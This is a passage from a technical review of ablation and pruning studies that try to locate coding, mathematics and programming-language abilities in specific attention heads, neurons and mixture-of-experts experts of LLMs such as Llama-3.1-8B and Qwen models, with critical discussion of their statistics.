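Here $\beta_0$ is the estimated accuracy of the intact model and $x_j$ is the change in accuracy from ablating head $j$. The first term measures how far the predicted accuracies are from the measured ones, and the second is the total size of the effects multiplied by a constant, $\lambda$. The Lasso therefore fits the measurements slightly less closely but gives fewer and smaller effects. The search returns the five heads with the most negative $x_j$.

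In theory, the number of measurements needed to find $k$ important heads among $N$ grows as $k\log(N/k)$. For five heads among 1,024, this is about 27 times an unknown constant. For code in Llama-3.1-8B, Bair and colleagues used 200 evaluations on 100 problems from MBPP and switched off about ten heads each time, so each head was off in only about two evaluations. They balanced the subsets so that every head was off about equally often. If each head had instead had an independent 1% chance of being in each subset, about 13% of the heads would never have been switched off.

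### Do the effects of heads add up?

Additivity is the more doubtful assumption. Suppose heads 2 and 5 in the toy model can stand in for each other, so accuracy falls by 30 points only when both are missing. The four drops in accuracy are then 0, 30, 0 and 0 points, and several solutions tie for the smallest total effect. In one of them, removing head 2, 4 or 5 lowers accuracy by 10 points each, although head 4 actually does nothing, and removing any other head raises it by 5 points.

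Real models have such backups. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), when one layer of attention heads was ablated, a later layer took over its function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) ablated heads one at a time in Pythia-1B and found that, for many heads in later layers, the rest of the model partly made up for the loss. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) looked at induction heads, which continue a repeated passage by copying what followed it the last time. Removing the five clearest examples from GPT-2 Large reduced this ability by only 3.6%.

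The separate effects of removing two parts of a group can also add up to more than the effect of removing the whole group. In four other models in the same study, removing only the five induction heads did hurt performance. But that loss plus the loss from removing the rest of their group was well over the loss from removing the whole group. We would expect this if both parts are needed for the job, because losing either one is enough to spoil it.

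Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, modelled such interactions directly. They took three layers of Llama-3.1-8B at a time, ablated random subsets of heads, and scored the model on multiple-choice history questions. They then fitted decision trees, which can represent the effects of combinations of heads. Models pruned using the results did better than models pruned using a Lasso that scored each head separately. Interactions accounted for more of the effect of ablation in deeper layers.

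Bair and colleagues assume additivity only for the few heads that matter most to a task. They compared their method with *ProxySPEX* on school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Removing the five heads that *ProxySPEX* found in 500 evaluations lowered accuracy by 41.9 points, against 41.1 for the five that their own method found in 300. *ProxySPEX* also had far fewer heads to search, 96 in three layers, and these included the two most important heads for mathematics. Ignoring interactions thus seems to do little harm when a task depends on one or two dominant heads, but code is a less favourable case. Whatever the task, the search will tend to find heads whose function other heads cannot take over, and these may not be the heads that contribute most to the task.

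### What the models lose

The general benchmark score is the average of HellaSwag, BoolQ, ARC Challenge and MMLU, four tests in which the model chooses among given answers. The scores are averages over three runs of the search with different random subsets.

| Model | Heads removed | Task score before (%) | Task score after (%) | Share of score lost | Change on general benchmarks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
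| Llama-3.1-8B | five for code | 58.4 | 46.7 | 20% | −0.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | five for code | 37.6 | 2.7 | 93% | −3.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | five for mathematics | 78.5 | 37.8 | 52% | −1.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | five for mathematics | 82.6 | 22.1 | 73% | −1.0 |

Removing these heads lowered Llama's MBPP score by a modest 11.7 points, but the drop is unlikely to be chance, since removing five random heads from the same model lowered it by only 1.2 points on average. HumanEval scores fell too, so the effect is not limited to one benchmark. Llama still kept four fifths of its MBPP score, so these heads are evidently necessary for some solutions but not for most of the programs it can write.

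In Qwen the heads come much closer to being necessary, but the damage is less clearly limited to programming. Most of the loss on general benchmarks comes from HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. Qwen's score on it fell from 80.4% to 71.3%. The average across the four general benchmarks fell 3.7 points from 73.3%, and since random guessing would average about 31%, the model lost about 9% of what it achieves beyond guessing. Qwen's intact score on MBPP is also oddly low, well below the 53.6% of the smaller 3B version. The larger model may often fail for reasons other than weak programming, such as writing its answer in the wrong format, and removing heads could make such failures more common.

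A bigger gap in the evidence is that Bair and colleagues give no mathematics scores for the models that lost their coding heads. These scores matter because mathematics, like code and unlike the general benchmarks, requires the model to write out a long answer. Removing one head in Qwen's first layer lowers code scores by 43.5 points, averaged over MBPP and HumanEval, and the general benchmarks by only 5.1, much like removing the five coding heads. But it also lowers mathematics by 40.5 points, so that head isn't specific to code, which the general benchmarks alone would not have revealed.

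Some indirect evidence suggests that writing code and solving math problems depend on different heads in Llama. Bair and colleagues list the heads that four kinds of search found for each task, and no head is listed for both MBPP (code) and GSM8K (math).

Mathematics is also far more concentrated in a few heads than code is. Two heads, L16H21 and L15H13 (layer and head numbers, counting from zero), account for 35 of the roughly 41 points that Llama loses on GSM8K. In one search for mathematics heads, removing only the top-ranked head lowered the score by 28.1 points, and removing all five lowered it by 48.4. In the corresponding search for code heads, removing only the top-ranked head lowered the score by 1.4 points, and removing all five lowered it by 16.0.

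These figures come from setting a head's output to zero, a value that later layers may rarely receive in normal use. For mathematics in Llama, Bair and colleagues also replaced the output with its average. Performance fell by 36.3 points instead of 40.6, so most of the damage comes from losing the information the heads carry.

### How stable is the search?

Removing the heads found by the search that needs less compute does almost as much damage as removing those found by a greedy search, at least in the single runs on Llama-3.1-8B that Bair and colleagues compare.

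| Search | Evaluations | Change on MBPP (points) | Change on general benchmarks, coding heads removed (points) | Change on GSM8K, mathematics heads removed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5,120 | −20.0 | −0.3 | −55.4 |
| One-shot greedy | 1,024 | −17.0 | −2.0 | −47.9 |
| Compressed sensing, unbalanced subsets | 200 | −9.4 | −0.6 | −39.5 |
| Compressed sensing, balanced subsets | 200 for code, 100 for mathematics | −16.0 | −2.0 | −48.4 |

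In this run, the balanced search lowered the code score by more than its three-run average of 11.7 points. That average is less than three fifths of the drop from greedy search, which also lowered the general benchmark scores less. So removing five well-chosen heads can probably lower Llama's code score by more than 11.7 points.

The evaluation counts exclude tuning. Bair and colleagues try several numbers and sizes of subsets and keep the setting that finds the heads whose removal lowers performance most on the 100 search problems. They recommend starting with three numbers and three sizes. Running all nine combinations separately would take 1,800 evaluations, more than one-shot greedy search but far fewer than full greedy search.

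Different search methods also pick out different heads as important. On GSM8K, Bair and colleagues used the top heads from one-shot greedy search as the standard and measured what share of them compressed sensing also found. With 100 evaluations, it found half of the top two and a third of the top five. With 300, it found two thirds of the top two and just over half of the top five. They explain the mismatch by saying that only two heads matter much in this task, so the remaining places go to heads that hardly differ from one another.

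The lists differ more for code than for mathematics. Four searches on MBPP, one with each method, returned five heads each. Only L24H31 appears in all four lists, L1H28 appears in two, and the other 14 heads appear once each. If the explanation for mathematics applies here, removing L24H31 causes most of the fall in performance, and the other heads in each list are largely noise. Alternatively, many heads may contribute a little to coding, so that removing any of several different sets of five causes a similar fall. Removing L24H31 alone, and then each set without it, would help distinguish these explanations. For now, the evidence for one recurring coding head in Llama is stronger than the evidence for a definite group of five.

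### Heads that nearly everything depends on

The search selects for heads whose removal damages code generation, regardless of the effect on other abilities. It therefore sometimes returns universal heads, which Bair and colleagues filter out before reporting the task-specific results. Part of the selectivity in those results comes from this filtering.

Llama-3.1-8B has three universal heads, all in its first two layers. Removing L1H29 does the most damage, lowering the model's code score by 63.4 points and its mathematics score by even more. The model then solves no problems on MBPP or HumanEval, where it produces only strings of backticks, the marks that open and close a block of code. On GSM8K it often repeats one sentence of its working, and on MMLU it scores slightly below random guessing. But its performance at rhyming and at listing swear words barely changes.

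L0H31 is hard to classify under any definition of a coding head. Removing it takes HumanEval from 68.3% to zero and lowers MBPP by 25.6 points, while simple arithmetic falls by only 2.6 points and the general benchmarks by 13.2. Subtracting the general fall from the MBPP fall gives L0H31 a selectivity of 12.4 points, slightly more than the 11.0 of the five coding heads together. Dividing the MBPP fall by the general fall reverses the order, with a ratio of about 2 for L0H31 and 17 for the coding heads. The ratio is closer to what "specific to code" should mean, but the 17 is very uncertain because the coding heads' general fall was only 0.7 points and varied by more than a point between runs.

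It is unclear why L0H31 matters. It attends overwhelmingly to the marker that opens every text. Many heads do this when they have nothing useful to attend to, because a head's attention weights must add up to one. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, ablated heads one at a time in three models and found that those attending mainly to the opening marker were usually expendable. However, removing some of these heads from the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B lowered its MMLU scores. Bair and colleagues suggest that L0H31 may help to set up this pattern for later heads. But *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that the pattern in Llama 3 8B disappeared when the first feed-forward block no longer contributed to the opening marker, so L0H31 cannot be the whole cause.

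Universal heads may also explain why the models performed poorly when Bair and colleagues kept only the task-specific heads. Ablating most of the other heads presumably removed L1H29, and removing that head alone brings Llama's coding score to zero. The experiment would then have failed no matter how much the task-specific heads contribute to coding.

*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes a gentler test for a coding task, which leaves the other heads running and only limits what they can attend to. In layers 20 to 63 of a model, only a chosen set of heads could attend to the part of the prompt with the upcoming step and the code so far. All heads in earlier layers worked as usual, because ablating those tends to break the model's writing. The model scored 0.81 on implementing the step when 122 chosen heads could attend to that part and 0.91 when 250 could, compared with 0.10 and 0.09 for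 equal numbers of random heads. A small share of heads can therefore be enough to pass on what the program should do, as long as the rest of the model still runs to write it.

### Heads or neurons?

These results seem to conflict with those of Pochinkov and Schoots, who found that pruning whole heads was the least selective and pruning feed-forward neurons was usually the most selective. Bair and colleagues write that capabilities lie in "sparse sets of attention heads rather than individual neurons", but they ablated only heads, so their experiments cannot support the claim about neurons. The two studies also differ in almost every other way.

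| | Pochinkov and Schoots | Bair and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | OPT, Galactica, Pythia and RoBERTa | instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 |
| How they choose units | activity on code relative to general text | fall in accuracy on programming problems |
| How much they remove | successive rounds, up to all neurons of one kind | five heads |
| Measure of coding | next-token accuracy | programs that pass tests |
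| Measure of other abilities | next-token accuracy on the Pile | four multiple-choice benchmarks |

Much of the conflict could come from choosing heads by activity, since a head that carries one crucial piece of information from the problem to the program may not be unusually active on code. The amount removed also matters. OPT-1.3B has 768 heads, so if each round removed 2% of them, as it did for neurons, the first round alone removed 15. A set that large could include heads needed for general text, which would hide the effect of removing a few code-specific ones. By contrast, five heads in Llama-3.1-8B have about as many weights of their own as 430 feed-forward neurons, or about 0.1% of the model's total of such neurons.

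Testing whole programs also makes small losses look large. If a program is 60 tokens long and the model has a 99% chance of avoiding a fatal mistake at each token, it succeeds 55% of the time. If the chance per token drops to 97%, it succeeds only 16% of the time. Such a drop might barely affect next-token accuracy or a multiple-choice score. The heads that Bair and colleagues found might therefore look far less selective by the measure that Pochinkov and Schoots used. Bair and colleagues' random-head control rules out the idea that any small loss of heads ruins a program, but it doesn't show how much removing the chosen heads would affect next-token prediction.

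A small set of neurons can also be necessary for writing code. In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, Yin, Gu and Shen (2025) set to zero about 1% of the neurons in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, choosing neurons that were active across five programming languages. The model had solved between 35% and 49% of the problems in each language, and afterward it solved none. The experiment tested only code, so the model may need these neurons for any text.

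Heads and neurons may do different parts of the same job. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found this division in Llama 3 8B for arithmetic problems like 226 − 68. A few heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where feed-forward neurons in the middle and later layers produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough for this. According to Bair and colleagues, that study had already identified L16H21 and L15H13, the two heads that matter most for mathematics in their own search. L16H21 tends to attend to the first number and L15H13 to the second.

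In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about instruction following. They copied the weights of single heads and neurons from a model trained to follow instructions into its base version, which lacked that training, and checked whether this restored the internal state associated with following an instruction. The heads in the middle layers mostly gathered and passed on signals from earlier parts, and later parts turned those signals into a response. Sun and colleagues warn that a part can look important because it collects signals from elsewhere, even if its own weights don't store the ability.

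If coding works in the same way, both findings could be right. Removing a few heads would cut off information that the rest of the model needs, and the score would fall at once. Removing neurons would take away many small pieces of the model's knowledge of code, so accuracy would decline gradually, as it did in OPT. But this extrapolates from arithmetic and instruction following, and it doesn't explain why attention neurons were as selective as feed-forward neurons in Pythia. A direct test would rank the heads and neurons of one model by how much damage removing them does, then remove equal numbers of weights and score code, mathematics and ordinary text by the same measures.

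## Can one programming language be separated from another?

Programming languages are much harder to separate from one another than code is from prose. The first evidence came from selective pruning experiments in 2023, which scored separability from 0 to 100%. In the larger OPT and Galactica models, code against the Pile scored 65 to 75%, while Python against code in general scored only 20 to 35%. In the smaller models, the scores were 45 to 65% and 0 to 20% respectively, and pruning for Python did little better than deleting neurons at random. Pochinkov and Schoots later found the same ordering.

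If a pruning curve has a single bend, its separability percentage equals the gap between the two abilities at the bend. A score of 35% could mean that the model keeps 40% of its original accuracy on Python and 75% on code in general.

Part of the low score comes from the choice of data. The retain set in Pochinkov and Schoots' experiment was a collection of code that included Python, so even removing Python perfectly would have lowered accuracy on it. If Python makes up a share $p$ of the retain set, the best possible score is roughly $100(1-p)$%. But the collection covers 32 languages, and Python would have to make up about two thirds of it to limit the score to 35%. Most of the shortfall must have another cause. Either the languages share neurons, or the pruning score fails to find the separate ones.

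### A score borrowed from human languages

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, devised a way to find the neurons that a model uses for one human language, called language activation probability entropy (LAPE). They ran text in each language through a model and recorded how often each feed-forward neuron had an activation above zero. If $p_k$ is the share of tokens in language $k$ on which a neuron is active, its score is

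$$-\sum_k q_k \ln q_k, \qquad q_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}.$$

The score is low for a neuron active mainly in one or two languages and high for one equally active in all. The selected neurons had scores in the lowest 1%, but each also had to be active on a large share of tokens in at least one language. The cutoff for that share was the 95th percentile of all activation shares.

Switching off the neurons for one human language in Llama 2 mostly damaged the model's performance in that language, but also weakened it in closely related ones. Switching off the Spanish neurons in the 70-billion-parameter version lowered GPT-4's average rating of the model's answers from 3.51 to 2.01 in Spanish and from 4.19 to 2.57 in French.

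Programming languages overlap even more, since many share keywords, operators and brackets. Four invented neurons illustrate how this overlap affects the score. The figure under each language is the share of that language's tokens on which the neuron is active.

| What the neuron responds to | C++ | Java | Python | Go | JavaScript | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go files in general | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
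| Code inside curly braces | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.46 |
| Code inside `for` loops | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.61 |
| One rare Go keyword | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

The loop neuron gets the highest possible score for five languages, so LAPE treats it as general. But Go has no `while` keyword and uses `for` for every loop, so Go programs might depend on this neuron more than programs in other languages do. LAPE would not detect that, because it measures how often a neuron is active, not what its activity does. The last neuron has a perfect score but fails the activity requirement. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (Kargaran, Liu and colleagues, 2025) computed a cutoff of 0.554 for Llama-3.1-8B, so a neuron had to be active on more than half of some language's tokens. This requirement favours neurons that respond to which language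 the text is in over neurons that handle a particular construct.

Yin and colleagues tried LAPE on Llama-3.1-8B with the five languages in the table. They set each language's neurons to zero and tested the model on HumanEval-X, a benchmark from *CodeGeeX* (2023) with handwritten C++, Java, JavaScript and Go versions of HumanEval's 164 Python problems. The model wrote three programs per problem and was scored by pass@3. In all five cases, removing a language's neurons hurt another language's score more than its own. Removing the Python neurons lowered the Python score by 8% of its original value and the JavaScript score by 36%. Removing the JavaScript neurons raised the JavaScript score by 15% and lowered the other four.

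LAPE seems to work better when measured by perplexity. Kargaran and colleagues applied it to eleven programming languages and English, again in Llama-3.1-8B, and removed 400 neurons per language. Perplexity rose mainly in the language whose neurons they removed. Removing more neurons widened the gap between that language and the rest for most languages, but the gap stayed small for Java and C#. In CodeLlama 7B, a Llama 2 model with much further training on code, only English had neurons whose removal clearly hurt it more than other languages. Kargaran and colleagues suggest that this extra training made the programming languages share neurons, which would fit the idea that heavy training on code made Pythia hard to separate.

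The two results for Llama-3.1-8B can both be right. Perplexity on Java files can rise because the model gets worse at predicting common boilerplate, even if it still solves every problem it solved before.

### Adding the effect on the model's errors

Yin and colleagues replaced LAPE with a programming-language specialisation score (PLS), which takes account of how much a neuron matters to the prediction. For neuron $n$ and language $L$, with code samples $s$ from a dataset $D_L$, it is

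$$\text{PLS}(n, L) = \mathbb{E}_{s \in D_L}\left[\,|a_n(s)| \cdot \left|\frac{\partial \ell(s)}{\partial a_n(s)}\right|\,\right].$$

Here $a_n(s)$ is the neuron's activation and $\ell(s)$ is the model's loss on the sample, which is high when the model predicts the code badly. The gradient gives the change in loss per unit of activation. Setting the neuron to zero removes its whole activation, so the product of gradient and activation is a rough estimate of how much the loss would change. If the loop neuron has an activation of 0.5 in both Go and Java, but a gradient of 0.4 in Go and 0.1 in Java, it scores 0.20 for Go and 0.05 for Java, a difference that LAPE would not detect.

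Taking absolute values discards the direction of the effect, so a neuron whose removal would improve the model's Go code gets the same score as one whose removal would worsen it by the same amount.

Yin and colleagues first drop neurons that score low in every language. They then keep a neuron only if its highest score is at least 1.5 times its second highest, and assign it to the language where it scores highest. Finally, they rank the remaining neurons by their highest score and take the top 1%. The second step excludes neurons that score almost equally in two languages, but still allows a good deal of sharing. A neuron that scores 1.5 for C++ and 1.0 for Java counts as a C++ neuron, although by this measure it matters two thirds as much to Java.

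In Llama-3.1-8B, the five sets together contain less than 0.7% of the neurons, counting both attention and feed-forward neurons. They range in size from 315 neurons for Go to 4,656 for Python. Yin and colleagues attribute this to some languages producing stronger activations and therefore higher scores. When pruning one set does more damage than pruning another, the number of neurons removed may be part of the reason.

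### Removing one language's neurons

For each set, Yin and colleagues also removed an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. The table gives the percentage change in each language's score, with the result of random removal in parentheses.

| Neurons removed | C++ | Java | Python | Go | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,290 for C++ | −85.9 (−34.6) | −35.8 (−14.8) | +3.9 (−21.0) | −28.1 (−29.8) | −23.9 (−38.8) |
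| 4,656 for Python | −38.5 (−23.1) | −25.9 (−18.5) | −82.9 (−18.4) | −22.8 (−10.5) | −77.6 (−8.9) |
| 315 for Go | −19.2 (−10.3) | 0.0 (+8.6) | −3.9 (+3.9) | −87.7 (−5.3) | +7.5 (+4.5) |
| 1,148 for JavaScript | −12.8 (−5.1) | +2.5 (+6.2) | +7.9 (+1.3) | +3.5 (+5.3) | −43.3 (−1.5) |

The 1,008 Java neurons fit the same pattern. Removing them lowered the Java score by 44.4%, while removing the same number of random neurons raised it by 3.7%.

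The result is clearest for Go. Removing 315 neurons, about one in 4,400, cut the model's Go score from 34.76% to 4.27%, or from 57 solved problems to 7. The number of Python problems it solved fell from 76 to 73.

Yin and colleagues describe the results as a sharp decline in the ablated language with minimal impact on others. This description fits the Go and JavaScript neurons but not the C++ and Python neurons. Removing the C++ or Python neurons lowered the scores of the other languages by more than a fifth in seven of eight cases. The Python neurons are nearly as important for JavaScript as for Python. Removing them lowered the Python score by 38.4 percentage points and the JavaScript score by 31.7, so the set's selectivity is only 6.7 points against JavaScript, compared with 30.5 against Go.

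Removing 2,290 random neurons lowered the C++ score by more than a third, so a good part of the 85.9% loss may have little to do with which neurons were removed. Java was the only other language that lost more from removing the C++ neurons than from removing random ones. Go and JavaScript did no worse than under random removal, and Python did better. This fits the explanation that C++ and Java share neurons because they share C-style syntax.

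Independent evidence supports both of these pairings. Kargaran and colleagues took programs that solve the same task in several languages and measured how often a program's closest match inside the model was its counterpart in another language. By this measure, Python's best match was JavaScript, and Java was close to the C family. But the link between Python and JavaScript may be specific to this model, since removing the Python neurons from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B barely affected JavaScript.

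In Llama-3.1-8B, the damage is also mostly in one direction, since removing the JavaScript neurons didn't harm Python. This may be because the Python set is four times as large. Removing only the 1,148 highest-scoring Python neurons would show whether the asymmetry remains.

Yin and colleagues call 12,087 neurons language-agnostic, and the model solved no problems without them. Removing the same number of random neurons, 0.9% of the total, cut scores by between 54% (Python) and 77% (Go). The selected neurons clearly matter more than random ones, but the model is so fragile that removing any one of many other sets of that size would probably also make it fail.

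### What 164 problems and one random draw can show

If a model solves a share $\hat\theta$ of $N$ problems, the usual standard error is $\sqrt{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)/N}$. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that error bars based on this formula are too narrow for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. At a score of zero they have no width, as if the model were certain to fail every possible problem. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives the paper recommends, gives a 95% range of 0 to 2.3% for a model that solves none of 164 problems.

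For Go, the Wilson interval is 28 to 42% before the Go neurons are removed and 2 to 9% after, so the drop is far too large to be chance. The evidence that the model kept its ability in other languages is weaker. The change in Python is −1.8 percentage points, with a margin of about 11 points either way if the two runs are treated as independent. Bowyer and colleagues also describe a paired comparison, which uses the change on each problem. It would usually narrow this range, but it requires per-problem results.

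The margin is about 11 points, so differences of fewer than roughly 18 problems are hard to tell from chance. That includes the 19.2% loss in C++ after removing the Go neurons, which is 15 problems. The only effect on another language in the table that is clearly worse than random removal is the loss in JavaScript after removing the Python neurons, with 15 problems solved instead of 61. The loss in Java after removing the C++ neurons is borderline, with 52 solved instead of 69.

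The gains are even smaller. Yin and colleagues suggest that JavaScript neurons may inhibit or compete with Python, because removing them improved Python by six problems. But removing 315 random neurons improved Java by seven problems.

The other weakness is that each chosen set is compared with only one random set, which a larger benchmark would not fix. The effect of random removal varied a lot from draw to draw. Removing 2,290 random neurons lowered the C++ score by 34.6%, but removing 4,656 lowered it by only 23.1%. Some of that difference is benchmark noise, and some may depend on which neurons were drawn, since Li and colleagues had found that deleting about 50 neurons could reduce newer models to nonsense. A chosen set that was no better than a random one would still do more damage than a single random set half the time, but it would do more damage than all of 30 random sets only once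 in 31 times.

Even so, the results as a whole are unlikely to be luck. Performance in each of the five languages fell more when its own neurons were removed than when random ones were, which would have a 1 in 32 chance of happening if the selection made no difference. The selection method therefore finds something specific to each language, though how much of the damage is specific remains uncertain.

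Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, studied the related question of whether a small group of attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks determines if a model continues in Python or in Rust, C# or PHP. They ranked the parts by the effect of ablating each one and searched among the top 12 for a group that carried the preference. To test the group, they copied its activations from, for example, a Rust prompt into a matching Python prompt and measured how far the model's prediction shifted toward Rust. They used 30 random sets for each comparison.

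Across five models and three languages, the group beat the random sets in only one of 15 cases. When Kumar and colleagues searched among the top 40 parts instead, it did so in six, including that one.

These experiments don't contradict the Go result, because they concern a preference between languages and use much larger units than single neurons. But they show that whether a function looks localised can depend on how many parts the search is allowed to keep. The 1.5 ratio and the top 1% in PLS are similar choices. Repeating the ablations with a ratio of 1.2 or 3, or with the top 0.1%, would show how much the sets and their selectivity depend on these thresholds.

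### Losing a language or losing the habit of writing it

HumanEval-X has the same 164 problems in every language. If a model still solves them in Python but not in Go after its Go neurons are removed, it can still work out the solutions, so that ability can't lie in the Go neurons. The model must have lost something it needs to turn a solution into working Go. A sub-model extracted for Go alone would have to include both this and the ability to work out solutions.

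That could be knowledge of Go's syntax and libraries, or it could be the model's tendency to keep writing Go once it has started. Tang and colleagues give an example of the second from human languages. They asked Llama 2, in Simplified Chinese, to describe reaching the top of Everest. When they turned off the neurons for Simplified Chinese, the model still wrote about the climb, but in a mixture of Traditional Chinese and English.

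Fairly small interventions can also change which programming language a model writes. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), strengthening a set of attention heads associated with the word "Python" made a model switch from JavaScript to Python on HumanEval-X problems. *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (2026) reports that adding a single direction to a model's internal state can steer it between Python and C++, and that this often works even when the prompt asks for the other language. Kumar and colleagues had less success with a similar technique, which made the target language's syntax the most likely next token in 9 of 45 cases, mostly at strengths that damaged the output.

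If the Go neurons mainly keep the model writing Go, removing them would lower the Go score as much as removing its knowledge of Go. Reading the failed programs could distinguish the two cases, since a solution that drifts into Python looks different from one that misuses a Go library. It could also reveal trivial lapses, such as an unused variable or import, which the Go compiler rejects even in an otherwise correct solution. *CodeGeeX* sorted the output of four earlier models by type of error and found that Go stood out for its many syntax errors, while in the other languages the most common failure was a program that ran but gave the wrong answer.

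## What happens when only the parts chosen for coding are kept?

The reverse test is to remove the parts that coding seems not to need and check whether the model can still program. Jha did this with the experts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Keeping the half that contributed most on code-heavy text preserved the model's HumanEval+ score. But when Jha instead kept the half most distinctive of code, the model solved only a fifth of the problems.

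### How Jha scored and deleted experts

Jha first ran 3.15 million tokens of text through the intact model. About 70% of the samples related to software: programming exercises, dialogues in which a model calls external tools, and logs of an AI agent fixing bugs. The other 30% were general chat.

For each token, the router gives its eight chosen experts weights called gates, which add up to one. The layer multiplies each expert's output vector by its gate and sums the results. If $X_e$ is the set of tokens sent to expert $e$, $g_e(x)$ its gate on token $x$ and $f_e(x)$ its output, the three main scores are

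$$\text{routing mass} = \sum_{x \in X_e} g_e(x), \qquad \text{mean norm} = \frac{1}{|X_e|}\sum_{x\in X_e} \lVert f_e(x)\rVert,$$

$$\text{REAP} = \frac{1}{|X_e|}\sum_{x \in X_e} g_e(x)\,\lVert f_e(x)\rVert.$$

Routing mass measures how heavily the router uses an expert, and mean norm measures how large the expert's output is when the router uses it. REAP, short for router-weighted expert activation pruning, measures how much of that output reaches the layer's sum. It comes from *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025). REAP averages only over the tokens that reach an expert, because averaging over all tokens could lead to pruning specialists that the router rarely picks but that add a lot when it does.

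| | Busy expert | Rare specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens received, out of 1,000 | 400 | 10 |
| Gate on each token | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Length of output vector | 2 | 5 |
| Routing mass | 40 | 3 |
| Mean norm | 2 | 5 |
| REAP | 0.2 | 1.5 |

Jha kept the same number of top-scoring experts in each layer and deleted the others, along with their rows in the router's matrix. In tests on a small synthetic model, this gave the same outputs as leaving those other experts in place and blocking the router from choosing them. The router selects a remaining expert in place of each deleted one, whereas Bair and colleagues silenced most attention heads without replacing them in their keep-only trials. This difference may be one reason why those trials failed and Jha's succeeded.

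### What half the experts can do

The table gives Jha's results with REAP.

| Experts kept | HumanEval+ (%) | MBPP+ (%) | Perplexity on code | Perplexity on general chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 89.0 | 77.2 | 5.38 | 5.20 |
| 75% | 89.0 | 75.9 | 5.42 | 5.80 |
| 50% | 89.6 | 72.8 | 5.49 | 12.00 |
| 37.5% | 86.0 | 73.3 | 5.89 | 30.99 |
| 25% | 78.7 | 65.9 | 5.45 | 30.92 |

With half the experts, the model gained five HumanEval+ problems and lost four. The 95% range for the difference runs from a loss of 3.1 points to a gain of 4.3. On MBPP+, which has more than twice as many problems, the model solved 17 fewer, a clear loss of 4.5 points (95% range 1.6 to 7.7). The kept half therefore can't quite do all the programming that the intact model can. Jha suggests that MBPP's more varied tasks draw on a wider range of experts. With a quarter of the experts, the model lost 10.3 points on HumanEval+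 and 11.3 on MBPP+.

Perplexity rose far more on general chat. It had more than doubled by the halfway point, even though chat made up 30% of the text that Jha used to choose the experts. Loss rose by 1.2 bits per token on chat and by 0.03 bits on code. Perplexity is a poor measure of what a model can no longer do, but Lasby and colleagues found a similar pattern in benchmark scores. They used REAP on programming exercises to remove half the experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an earlier model from the same family. Its average score fell from 55.8% to 54.1% on coding and from 72.1% to 50.3% on multiple-choice questions. *OMP-MoE* (2026) chose experts by a different method and also kept most of this model's coding ability. Its HumanEval score fell from 93.3% to 89.6% after half the experts were removed.

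Which experts stay matters a great deal. These are the HumanEval+ scores for the five ways of choosing that Jha compared:

| Experts kept by | Half kept (%) | Quarter kept |
|---|---|---|
| REAP | 89.6 | 78.7% |
| Mean norm | 88.4 | 72.0% |
| Routing mass | 87.2 | collapse |
| Contrastive score | 20.1 | collapse |
| Random choice | 31.1 | collapse |

Three random halves of the experts averaged 26.8%, so the random result was not due to one unusual draw. With a random quarter of its experts, the model could not complete a one-line function. REAP does not lead on every model, and on Gemma-4-26B-A4B routing mass did much better than REAP.

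The model keeps most of its coding ability with half its experts, whether REAP or routing mass chooses them, but the two methods choose rather different halves. Scores based on output size and scores based on routing agreed on only 56 to 64% of the experts they kept, when two random halves would agree on 50%. Since different halves can each support most of the model's coding, it would be wrong to call either one the location of that ability. Both halves may contain a core that coding depends on, with many experts able to fill the remaining places.

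Substitution is a general problem with keep-only tests. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) look for the smallest set of units that preserves a narrow behaviour, such as completing "The war lasted from the year 1743 to the year 17" with a later year. They warn that silencing the other units may lead the search to a new way of doing the task instead of the one the intact model uses, so they replace those units' activations with ones from a nearly identical prompt that has a different right answer. In GPT-2, a small early model, they could replace the activations of 94% of the attention heads this way and still get 99% accuracy on the year task. Nobody has run this version of the test on coding, and whole programs have no obvious equivalent of the nearly identical prompt.

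### Experts chosen on other kinds of text

Experts chosen using text other than code serve code badly, as we'd expect if the experts kept for coding are at all specific to it. In *Less is MoE*, He, Zou and colleagues (2026) used school mathematics problems to choose which half of Qwen1.5-MoE's experts to remove, and the model's scores on HumanEval and MBPP collapsed. They conclude that whole experts are the wrong unit to prune, because a model's abilities are spread across all its experts but concentrated in a few neurons inside them. Jha replies that removing whole experts works when the text used to score them matches the task. Lasby and colleagues also saw coding ability collapse when they chose experts using C4, a large collection of web pages, and several of their pruned models solved no programming problems.

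Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the clearest figures in *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning*. They removed only a quarter of the experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B and tested it on EvalPlus (which includes HumanEval+ and MBPP+), school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH-500) and multiple-choice questions.

| Experts removed | EvalPlus (%) | GSM8K (%) | MATH-500 (%) | Multiple choice (%) |
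|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 87.1 | 92.3 | 80.2 | 73.7 |
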